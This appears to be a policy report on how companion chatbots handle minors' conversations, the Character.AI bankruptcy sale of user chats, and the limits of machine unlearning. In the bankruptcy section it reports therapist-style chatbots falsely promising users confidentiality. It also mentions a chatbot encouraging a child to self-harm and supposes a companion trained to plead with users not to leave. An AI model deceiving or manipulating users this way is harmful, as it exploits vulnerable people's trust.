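In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Character Technologies, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, to explain how their companion chatbots affect teenagers as well as younger children. It asked how they make money from engagement, test for harm, enforce age limits, and use or share what people tell the chatbots. The answers could show whether companies train on teenagers' conversations and reward models for keeping teenagers talking, which outsiders can't see. The inquiry is a study, not an enforcement case, and the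 FTC doesn't appear to have published any findings.

### Europe and Britain

In the EU, children can consent to an online service's use of their data from the age of 16, unless their country has set a lower age, which can't be below 13. The age is 15 in France and 16 in Germany, so a 15-year-old needs a parent's consent in Germany but not in France. When a parent's consent is needed, the company must make reasonable efforts to check that the parent gave it.

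These ages apply only when a company relies on consent. If it trains on the basis of legitimate interests, it doesn't have to ask the daughter or her parents, although under the GDPR it must give particular weight to a child's interests when balancing them against its own. Her account of her father's violence wouldn't automatically count as sensitive data, because family violence isn't on the GDPR's list. If she mentioned panic attacks or an injury, the stricter rules on health data would apply.

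Britain lets children consent to online services' use of their data from age 13, but it still protects older teenagers. The Information Commissioner's Office has a children's code that covers any online service under-18s are likely to use, even one meant for adults. Under the code, companies should set privacy high by default, collect only the data they need for the part of the service the child is using, and avoid nudging children into weaker settings. Training on a 15-year-old's confidences by default seems hard to reconcile with these standards. The regulator and the courts take the code into account when they apply data protection law, although it isn't itself a statute.

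The regulator's main case applying these rules to a chatbot concerned Snap's My AI. In October 2023, the regulator provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the risks My AI posed to users aged 13 to 17. It closed the case in May 2024, after Snap carried out a more thorough assessment.

### How companies treat teenagers' chats

Companies' rules differ more than the law requires. The Stanford researchers reported on several of these rules in 2025, and OpenAI introduced parental controls that September. Companies may have changed their rules since then.

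| Chatbot | Minimum age | Training on minors' chats |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13, with a parent's permission under 18 | Apparently on by default; a parent with a linked account can turn it off |
| Gemini | 13, or younger on an account a parent manages | Only if the teenager opts in; Google said it would not train on chats from under-13s' accounts |
| Copilot | 13 | Microsoft said it did not use them to build language models |
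| Claude | 18 | No accounts allowed, but no age verification at sign-up |

Google and Microsoft offer Gemini and Copilot to teenagers and, by default, do not train on their chats. This weakens any argument that such training is necessary to give teenagers access.

Some companies have restricted minors' access instead. Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters but left its general assistant available. Character.AI removed open-ended chats for minors but kept other features. These restrictions are narrower than the bans described in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. The attorneys general in Character.AI's bankruptcy case object that the company's limits are voluntary, incomplete and easy for a buyer to reverse, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*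 (2026).

All these rules fail if a 15-year-old says she is 19. Her chats then go into training on an adult's terms.

### Checking ages without collecting more secrets

To leave minors' chats out of training, a company has to work out which users are minors, and the most reliable ways to do that require sensitive data. It can ask for an identity document, estimate age from a photograph of the user's face, or infer age from the user's behavior. In October 2025 the messaging company Discord reported that a breach at a contractor may have exposed about 70,000 users' identity documents, submitted in disputes about their age. A teenager who had told a chatbot about abuse would have even more reason to fear a leak that connected her account to her face and legal name.

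Kentucky's complaint faults Character.AI both for collecting children's data and for lacking effective age verification, since a child can still get into open-ended chats by entering a false birth date.

The FTC faced the same conflict when it amended its rule. A company asked it to exempt photographs used to estimate age from COPPA's requirements, and the FTC didn't. But in February 2026 it announced that it would not enforce the rule against companies that collected information solely to check age, if they met conditions such as not keeping it longer than necessary. The commentary on the amended rule also notes that age information from a source other than the child, such as a reliable platform, isn't information collected from the child. Under a California law along these lines, operating systems and app stores are due to start sending apps a user's age bracket in January 2027, so the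 app would learn that the daughter is 13 to 15 without seeing a document. The bracket comes from whoever sets up the device, so it can still be wrong.

A company needs far less certainty about a user's age to leave her chats out of training than to lock her out of a service, which is the decision much of the debate about age checks focuses on. An adult who is wrongly locked out has to prove her age to get back in, but she loses nothing if her chats are wrongly left out of training.

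Suppose an app has 10 million users, a million of them minors, and a rough age predictor that catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 10% of the adults. If the company excluded everyone flagged from training, it would exclude 900,000 minors and 900,000 adults, and miss 100,000 minors. A more cautious setting that caught 98% of minors but flagged 30% of adults would miss only 20,000 minors. The company would lose the chats of 2.7 million adults but keep those of 6.3 million. If it used the same setting to control access, it would have to ask 2.7 million adults for identification.

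OpenAI began using age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026, mainly to decide which users get its safeguards for teenagers, so the technique is practical at scale. But it may be inaccurate. Zaman and Garimella's model did badly at guessing adults' age brackets from their ChatGPT histories, and a teenager's conversation about her parents may look much like a young adult's. Prediction also means analysing intimate chats to learn something new about the person. A company should therefore use the result only to protect minors, never to choose ads or shape replies to keep them talking.

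### When a parent must not know

Requiring parental consent assumes that the parent is on the child's side. That is usually true, and a parent may understand the risks of training much better than an 11-year-old does. But asking for consent could be dangerous for a girl who has written about her father in the app. The request would tell him that she uses it, and if he could read the chats, he would learn what she had said about him. She might stop writing to the app.

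Asking him only about training would be less intrusive, but the result would be absurd. He would be protecting the privacy of a child he had harmed if he refused, and giving the company permission to train on an account of his own violence if he agreed.

Character.AI's "Parental Insights", introduced in March 2025, shows parents how long their child spends on the service and which characters the child talks to most, but not what they say. Kentucky criticizes this because parents can't intervene in a harmful chat they can't see, which is a real problem when a chatbot encourages a child to cut herself. But the same limit would help protect a girl whose father is a danger to her. It might not protect her enough, since he could infer a good deal from seeing that she spends two hours a night on the service, mostly with a character called "Therapist". OpenAI doesn't normally show parents their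 teenager's conversations either, but it may alert a linked parent to signs of serious danger. If the girl's father is the linked parent, the alert could go to him.

Some laws already make exceptions to parental consent for counselling. The GDPR's preamble says that parental consent should not be necessary for preventive or counselling services offered directly to a child, and Britain exempts such services from its age rule. California lets people aged 12 or over consent to outpatient counselling if they are mature enough to take part, although the professional must involve a parent unless that would be inappropriate. A general chatbot doesn't clearly qualify as a counselling service under any of these rules. It also has no professional who can judge whether telling a parent would help or make matters worse.

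Asking the teenager herself, as New York does, protects her secret but leaves the decision to a frightened 15-year-old. The reasons to doubt that the man with the relapse gave meaningful consent apply more strongly to her. She has less experience of how companies use data, and she may believe the companion is her friend and would never ask for anything that could hurt her.

The simplest protection is not to train on minors' chats, so that neither the child nor a parent has to be asked for consent to training. Decisions about whether the child can use the service, and what parents can see, would then be separate from training. The rule should cover feedback signals as well as what the child writes.

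The drawback is that chatbots would learn less about how teenagers ask for help, even though teenagers will keep asking them for it. But developers can study this without enrolling every young user by default. American rules for federally supported research usually require a parent's permission for studies of minors. An ethics board can waive that requirement where it isn't a reasonable way to protect them, for example with neglected or abused children, but another safeguard must replace it. A developer could work with researchers under the same standard, recruiting teenagers through youth services with a counsellor available, and use their conversations to test how its chatbot responds to someone like the daughter.

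## Can the conversations be sold, and can their use be undone?

A company's promises about intimate conversations last only as long as the company does. Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, went bankrupt in October 2026, and its users' chats became part of the assets it had to sell.

### The Character.AI bankruptcy

According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October under Chapter 11, which lets a business deal with its debts and sell assets under a court's supervision. It divided the sale in two. Disney had offered $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's technology, and other bidders could compete for everything else, including the app, the brand, the AI models and the users' accounts.

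Two days later, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice listing nine conditions for any buyer. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* that one condition was that the buyer honour users' existing opt-outs. Some of the chats were with characters that could present themselves as therapists or doctors, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

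On 27 October the US Trustee, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, objected too. According to Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, it called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" about whether the company could sell chat histories. The policy allowed personal information to be transferred if the company was sold. But when asked whether conversations were private, a chatbot had answered that it would share nothing without the user's explicit permission. The company had also updated the policy on 1 July, while it was looking for a buyer. The Trustee wanted the company to show what earlier versions had told users and how it had announced the changes.

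That chatbot's answer wasn't an isolated case. In November, the Consumer Federation of America wrote to the judge about tests in which all five of the most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters told a researcher that their conversation was confidential. *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) quotes one reply promising that anything the user shared "stays just between you and me". Tests of five characters that pose as therapists can't show how often a general assistant makes such promises, but users of these characters had a specific reason to believe their chats would stay private.

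At a hearing on 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon indicated that he would overrule the objections to the auction rules (Rijo, 2026, *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*). He encouraged the company to consider a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser to the court, but did not require one. The court later ordered the appointment, and on 18 November the Trustee named Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert. Her task covers AI-related assets as well as accounts and chats (Nguyen, 2026, *Keeping Kids Safe*).

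By then the company had chosen an opening bidder for the platform. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC was formed on 13 November and became the opening bidder the next day with an offer of $10 million. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge approved the bidder only on condition that its backer be disclosed, and that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Giella notes that the Trustee and the ombudsman then dropped their objections to the choice of bidder. Dropping those objections is a much narrower step than approving the transfer of the chats.

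The contract, signed on 16 November, depended on a court order letting the chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". The order also had to free the buyer from liability for users' earlier interactions with the chatbots, and could not impose duties the buyer had not accepted. According to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, Character Technologies made promises in the contract about users' consent, age checks and minors, but these lapsed at closing, and the buyer made no privacy commitments for the period after that.

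The states, now 41 and the District of Columbia, asked the court to reject these terms. They counted more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The chats were linked to users' profiles, internet addresses and, for users the company had flagged, risk scores. The buyer could resell the data and ignore requests to delete it, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026).

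On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid worth more than $32 million. The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its licence for $20 million. The court still has to approve both sales at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around 31 December. As of 5 December, the ombudsman doesn't appear to have published a report.

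### Selling a business or selling its data

In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that it is selling user data "to a data buyer". It says the buyer will keep running the platform, and that users' information has to move with the platform so they can still open their accounts and old chats. It also says the buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18 or data associated with them.

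Someone who has talked to the same character for two years may be far more upset to lose the conversations than to have them sold. But a buyer that keeps the app running could also train on the chats, show ads based on them or sell copies. Whether it is allowed to depends on the final contract and the court's order, not on whether the deal is called the sale of a business or of a database.

Excluding minors is a real concession if the final terms match the announcement, because in November the states described minors' chats as part of the sale. But the exclusion can only cover accounts that the company recognizes as belonging to minors, so the account of a teenager who gave a false age could still go to the buyer.

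Many of the adults may never hear about the sale. The Trustee put monthly users at 12 million worldwide, so at least 9 million of the 21 million American accounts were probably idle. The company has told users that they can delete their accounts or export their data. The states say the buyer would have no duty to honour requests made after the sale closes, so it would be wise for users to make them before then.

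Buyers may also want such data mainly for training. Smalley mentions that Google offered the defunct Spirit Airlines $10 million for employees' personal data to train models. Emotional conversations would be much harder to collect from scratch than most office records, so they are valuable to a developer even if the app that gathered them is failing.

### What bankruptcy law requires

The modern American rule grew out of the case of Toysmart, an online toy shop that failed in 2000. It had promised never to share customers' information, then tried to sell its customer list. The FTC sued, and proposed a settlement that would let Toysmart sell the list only with the rest of the website, and only to a buyer in a related business that agreed to follow the original privacy policy. Many states thought even this was too lenient. A Disney subsidiary eventually paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed.

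In 2005 Congress wrote a rule for such sales into the Bankruptcy Code. Rijo (2026), in *39 states and DC say Character.ai user data needs a privacy ombudsman*, identifies sections 332 and 363(b)(1) as the ones the states invoked. They work in three steps:

1. The court asks whether the company had told customers that it would not transfer their personal information to unaffiliated parties, and whether that policy was in force when it filed for bankruptcy. If not, this rule doesn't restrict the sale.
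2. If it had, the company may still sell the information in a way that is consistent with the policy.
3. If the sale departs from the policy, the court can approve it only after an ombudsman has been appointed and a hearing has taken place. The court must consider the circumstances of the sale and find that nobody has shown it would violate other laws.

The ombudsman can advise the court on the privacy policy, the likely harm to consumers and ways of reducing it, but cannot veto a sale. The judge can refuse a sale or attach conditions. Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the privacy group EPIC, therefore overstates the point when she describes bankruptcy, in a quote in EPIC's *AI Weekly*, as more or less a free way out of privacy obligations. But a user's protection does come to depend on the judge's decision rather than the company's promise.

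Character Technologies argues that its policy already permits the transfer. If the court agrees, the sale passes at the first or second step. The states point out that the same policy told users "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". A company could argue that selling the whole business is different from selling data, but a user would be unlikely to read the sentence that way.

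The first step is weak because it relies on the policy in force on the day of filing, rather than the version in force when people confided. A company heading for bankruptcy could remove an awkward promise a few months before filing. No public evidence shows that Character Technologies did this in July, but that possibility explains why the Trustee asked for the earlier versions.

The definition of personal information also fits these conversations poorly. Congress had customer lists in mind, and the definition covers names, home and email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers, plus other facts that would identify a person when linked to one of these. A company could remove the account details from the relapsed man's message and argue that the definition no longer covered the rest, although Marta would recognize him from the bakery and the wedding.

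Other laws continue to apply. The states argue that handing over information about children under 13 without their parents' permission would break federal law, and the FTC could treat a buyer's change of terms as unfair or deceptive, as it did with Gateway Learning. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that the buyer would be bound by the existing policy and could change its practices with users' consent, but the states read the contract as freeing the buyer from the policy altogether. The judge could settle this by requiring the buyer, in the sale order, to follow the existing policy.

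Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the template contract for bidders contained none of the states' nine conditions. The company has met one of the two important conditions of the Toysmart standard, that it sell the data with the rest of the business. The November contract didn't meet the other, that the buyer commit to keeping the old promises.

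### Orders to destroy a model

Excluding minors' chats from the sale doesn't exclude what the company's models learned from them. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) points out that Character Technologies is selling the models too, and that the company discloses that it trains on users' interactions. In a November filing, the states asked the judge to exclude from the sale certain sensitive data and the models trained on it. They cited cases in which the FTC had obtained model deletion orders, which require a company to destroy models it built from improperly obtained data.

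Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company let users believe the app would apply face recognition to their photos only if they turned it on, when for most users it was on by default and they couldn't turn it off. Everalbum also used faces from users' photos to develop face recognition technology, and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, it had to delete those photos and any face data it had collected without users' consent. It also had to destroy any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information.

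The 2022 case against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo is closer to Character.AI's. Kurbo was a weight-management app for children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that it collected children's personal information without properly notifying parents or getting their consent, and that its sign-up process encouraged younger children to say they were at least 13. The companies paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy the data, along with any models or algorithms built from it.

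The remedy extends to the model because deleting the data alone would let a company keep the benefit of using it. Jones argues that if Character.AI used children's conversations unlawfully, deleting the text would still leave it with a better product to sell. A fine might take away that benefit, but a regulator would have to estimate how much the conversations were worth, which is unnecessary if it orders the model destroyed.

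Destroying a model can also be far out of proportion to the violation. On a strict reading of "in whole or in part", an entire model could have to be destroyed because of one child's chat among millions. That would also hurt people who had done nothing wrong, including adults attached to their AI companions and creditors waiting to be paid from the sale, some of whom could be people the company had harmed. A court could reasonably distinguish between a stray chat that got past an honest age check and the routine use of children's conversations to improve the product.

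Everalbum and Kurbo both settled, so neither case produced a contested ruling on how far this remedy extends. In both cases, a regulator had a specific complaint about how the company had obtained its data. Judge Shannon is deciding whether to approve a sale. Kentucky alleges that Character Technologies unlawfully trained on minors' chats, but no court has yet found that it did.

Excluding a model from the sale is less drastic than destroying it. The model would stay with the bankrupt company, which could try to sell it later unless the court ordered otherwise. The judge would need to know which models were affected. According to Jones, the states' filings show that the company told its proposed buyer it had kept records of where each model's transferred training data came from and which consents and policies applied. If those records are as good as the company's statement suggests, an independent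 expert could check them before the sale closes.

Any order to destroy a model would also have to cover copies. If Disney's licence includes a trained model, destroying the platform's version would leave Disney's untouched. Other models may also be affected, because developers often train new models on an older model's replies. If the older model was trained on a child's chat, it is unclear whether a new model trained on its replies, but not on the chat, was developed "in part" from that child's information.

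### Retraining without the data

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain data. The most reliable way is to retrain the model without that data. The cost depends mostly on how much of the training the developer has to repeat.

A common estimate of the computing needed to train a language model is:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

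Retraining a model with 8 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10²² operations. A chip that does 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 16,700 hours. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, retraining would cost about $33,000. A model with a hundred times as many parameters, trained on a hundred times as much text, would cost 10,000 times as much, or about $330 million.

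Removing the chats costs far less if the company used them only for fine-tuning. Repeating the fine-tuning of the 8-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens would take about 33 hours on one chip and cost less than $70. Staff time and safety testing would cost much more than the computing. So if a company built its companion app by fine-tuning someone else's model, its claim that it can't afford to remove a group of users' chats deserves a good deal of suspicion.

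Retraining after every request would still be impractical. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed splitting the data into shards, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. To remove one person's data, the developer retrains only the model trained on that person's shard. With 20 shards, one request means retraining on a twentieth of the data. But 50 requests from randomly chosen users would on average require retraining 18 or 19 of the 20 models. Each model also learns from less data, which tends to make it worse.

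A simpler policy is to collect deletion requests and honour them all when training the next model. Anthropic promises something similar, saying it will leave deleted chats out of future training. This policy doesn't protect users from the current model, and it works for later models only if the company also leaves out anything derived from the chats, such as artificial conversations based on them and reward models trained on users' reactions.

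### Approximate unlearning

Other methods adjust the finished model. One of the simplest reverses training for the text to be forgotten, while continuing ordinary training on other text so that the model doesn't lose its general abilities. The procedure tries to minimize:

total loss = loss on text to keep − λ × loss on text to forget

Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. Because of the minus sign, training pushes the model to predict the unwanted text badly, and λ (lambda) sets how strong that push is. If lambda is too small, the model may still reproduce the text, but too large a value can make it start to write nonsense.

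Suppose a company used this method on the woman's conversations about her violent husband. The goal would be for the model to treat his name much like any other, as it would if it had never seen the conversations. If the company instead made his name as unlikely as possible, the model would rank it last among thousands of names, which would reveal that the model had been altered. The company would also have to avoid damaging the model's general knowledge of domestic violence, which other users need.

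Some methods instead train the model to give a harmless substitute answer. In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Eldan and Russinovich used this approach to make a 7-billion-parameter model stop producing most details from the books. It took about one hour on a single chip, far less computing than the original training. But a model that has learned to give a different answer may still contain the original one.

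### Testing whether anything was removed

Unlearning has worked if nobody can tell the resulting model from one retrained without the data. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison possible with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Because the authors didn't exist, a model could know about them only from the researchers' fine-tuning. The methods tested did not come close to matching a retrained model without also damaging other abilities.

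A company that uses unlearning to avoid retraining rarely has a retrained model to compare with. It can instead use the memorization tests from the extraction research, measuring the exposure of the husband's name or trying membership inference on the woman's messages. But in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy* (2024), Hayes and colleagues showed that attacks tailored to individual examples could find traces that weaker, general tests missed.

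The tests also have to allow for later changes to the model, such as fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then tested them on others that couldn't be worked out from the first set. For facts learned in pre-training, this recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning, which suggests that most of the information was still in the weights.

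Unlearned knowledge can return without anyone trying to recover it. Companies often quantize a model, storing its weights less precisely so that it runs more cheaply. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that models unlearned with methods that also protected general abilities kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision, but 83% when the weights were reduced to four bits each. This is probably because those methods change the weights only slightly, and rounding can undo such small changes. A buyer that wanted to cut Character.AI's running costs could therefore bring back knowledge the seller had tried in good faith to remove.

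*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports better results. Lee, Foote and colleagues first suppressed unwanted abilities in a model, then trained a partly randomized copy to imitate its outputs. Most of the suppressed knowledge did not pass to the copy. In their tests, the copy resisted attempts to recover that knowledge about as well as a model retrained on filtered data, and the method used 60% to 80% as much computing, a modest saving. But the tests targeted broad abilities, such as arithmetic, in small models, and removing one woman's story is a different problem.

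Even full retraining can leave the removed data at risk if someone has the old model. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) compared models from before and after exact removal and used the differences to guide extraction. This doubled the attack's success in some cases, because the differences pointed to what had been removed. A company that retrains should therefore destroy earlier versions, which is harder once it has sold or licensed copies.

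All this work tests whether a model retains certain text, facts or skills. It provides much less evidence about whether a model retains a way of treating people. If a companion chatbot had learned from teenagers' long sessions to plead with people not to leave, removing what the teenagers wrote would not remove that behavior. The developer would have to discard the reward model and repeat the training that used it.

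### Choosing a remedy

The options differ in cost and in how sure anyone can be of the result. The computing costs below are based on the two example models above.

| Remedy | Cost | Certainty | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the stored chats | Low | High for the text, if the company finds backups and contractors' copies | Everything the models learned |
| Approximate unlearning | Low computing cost, but careful testing | Low, since information can return | Traces in the weights |
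| Repeat fine-tuning without the chats | Under $70 in computing for the small model, plus staff and testing | High, if the chats were used only at that stage | Older copies, and reward models or artificial data based on the chats |
| Retrain from the beginning | About $33,000 in computing for the small model and $330 million for the large one, plus staff and testing | High, if the company has good records | The same |
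| Destroy the model | Loss of the product until a replacement is ready | Complete for that copy | Other copies and later models trained on its replies |

Deleting the stored conversation removes most of the risk to the man who mentioned his relapse once to a large chatbot, and a $330 million retraining to remove the small remaining risk would be hard to justify. He has a much stronger case for keeping the message out of the next model's training data, because that would cost the company almost nothing.

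The woman who confided in a companion app every night is at greater risk, so she has more reason to ask for retraining. Approximate unlearning might help while the company prepares a new version, but she shouldn't have to rely on it.

For Character.AI's minors, the decision depends on the company's records. If they show that the minors' chats were used only in fine-tuning, the court could allow the sale on condition that the buyer repeats the fine-tuning without them, discards the reward models they shaped and destroys the old versions by a set deadline. The computing would probably cost very little next to a $32 million bid. But the buyer would also need people who understood the models. Harrison Dupré reports that Disney plans to hire most of the company's workforce, and the November contract required Smirks and Pangs to take on only one employee, the company's top lawyer. If the records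 can't show where the minors' chats went, no existing test could establish that a model was free of them, and the judge would have to choose between excluding that model from the sale and accepting the uncertainty on the children's behalf.
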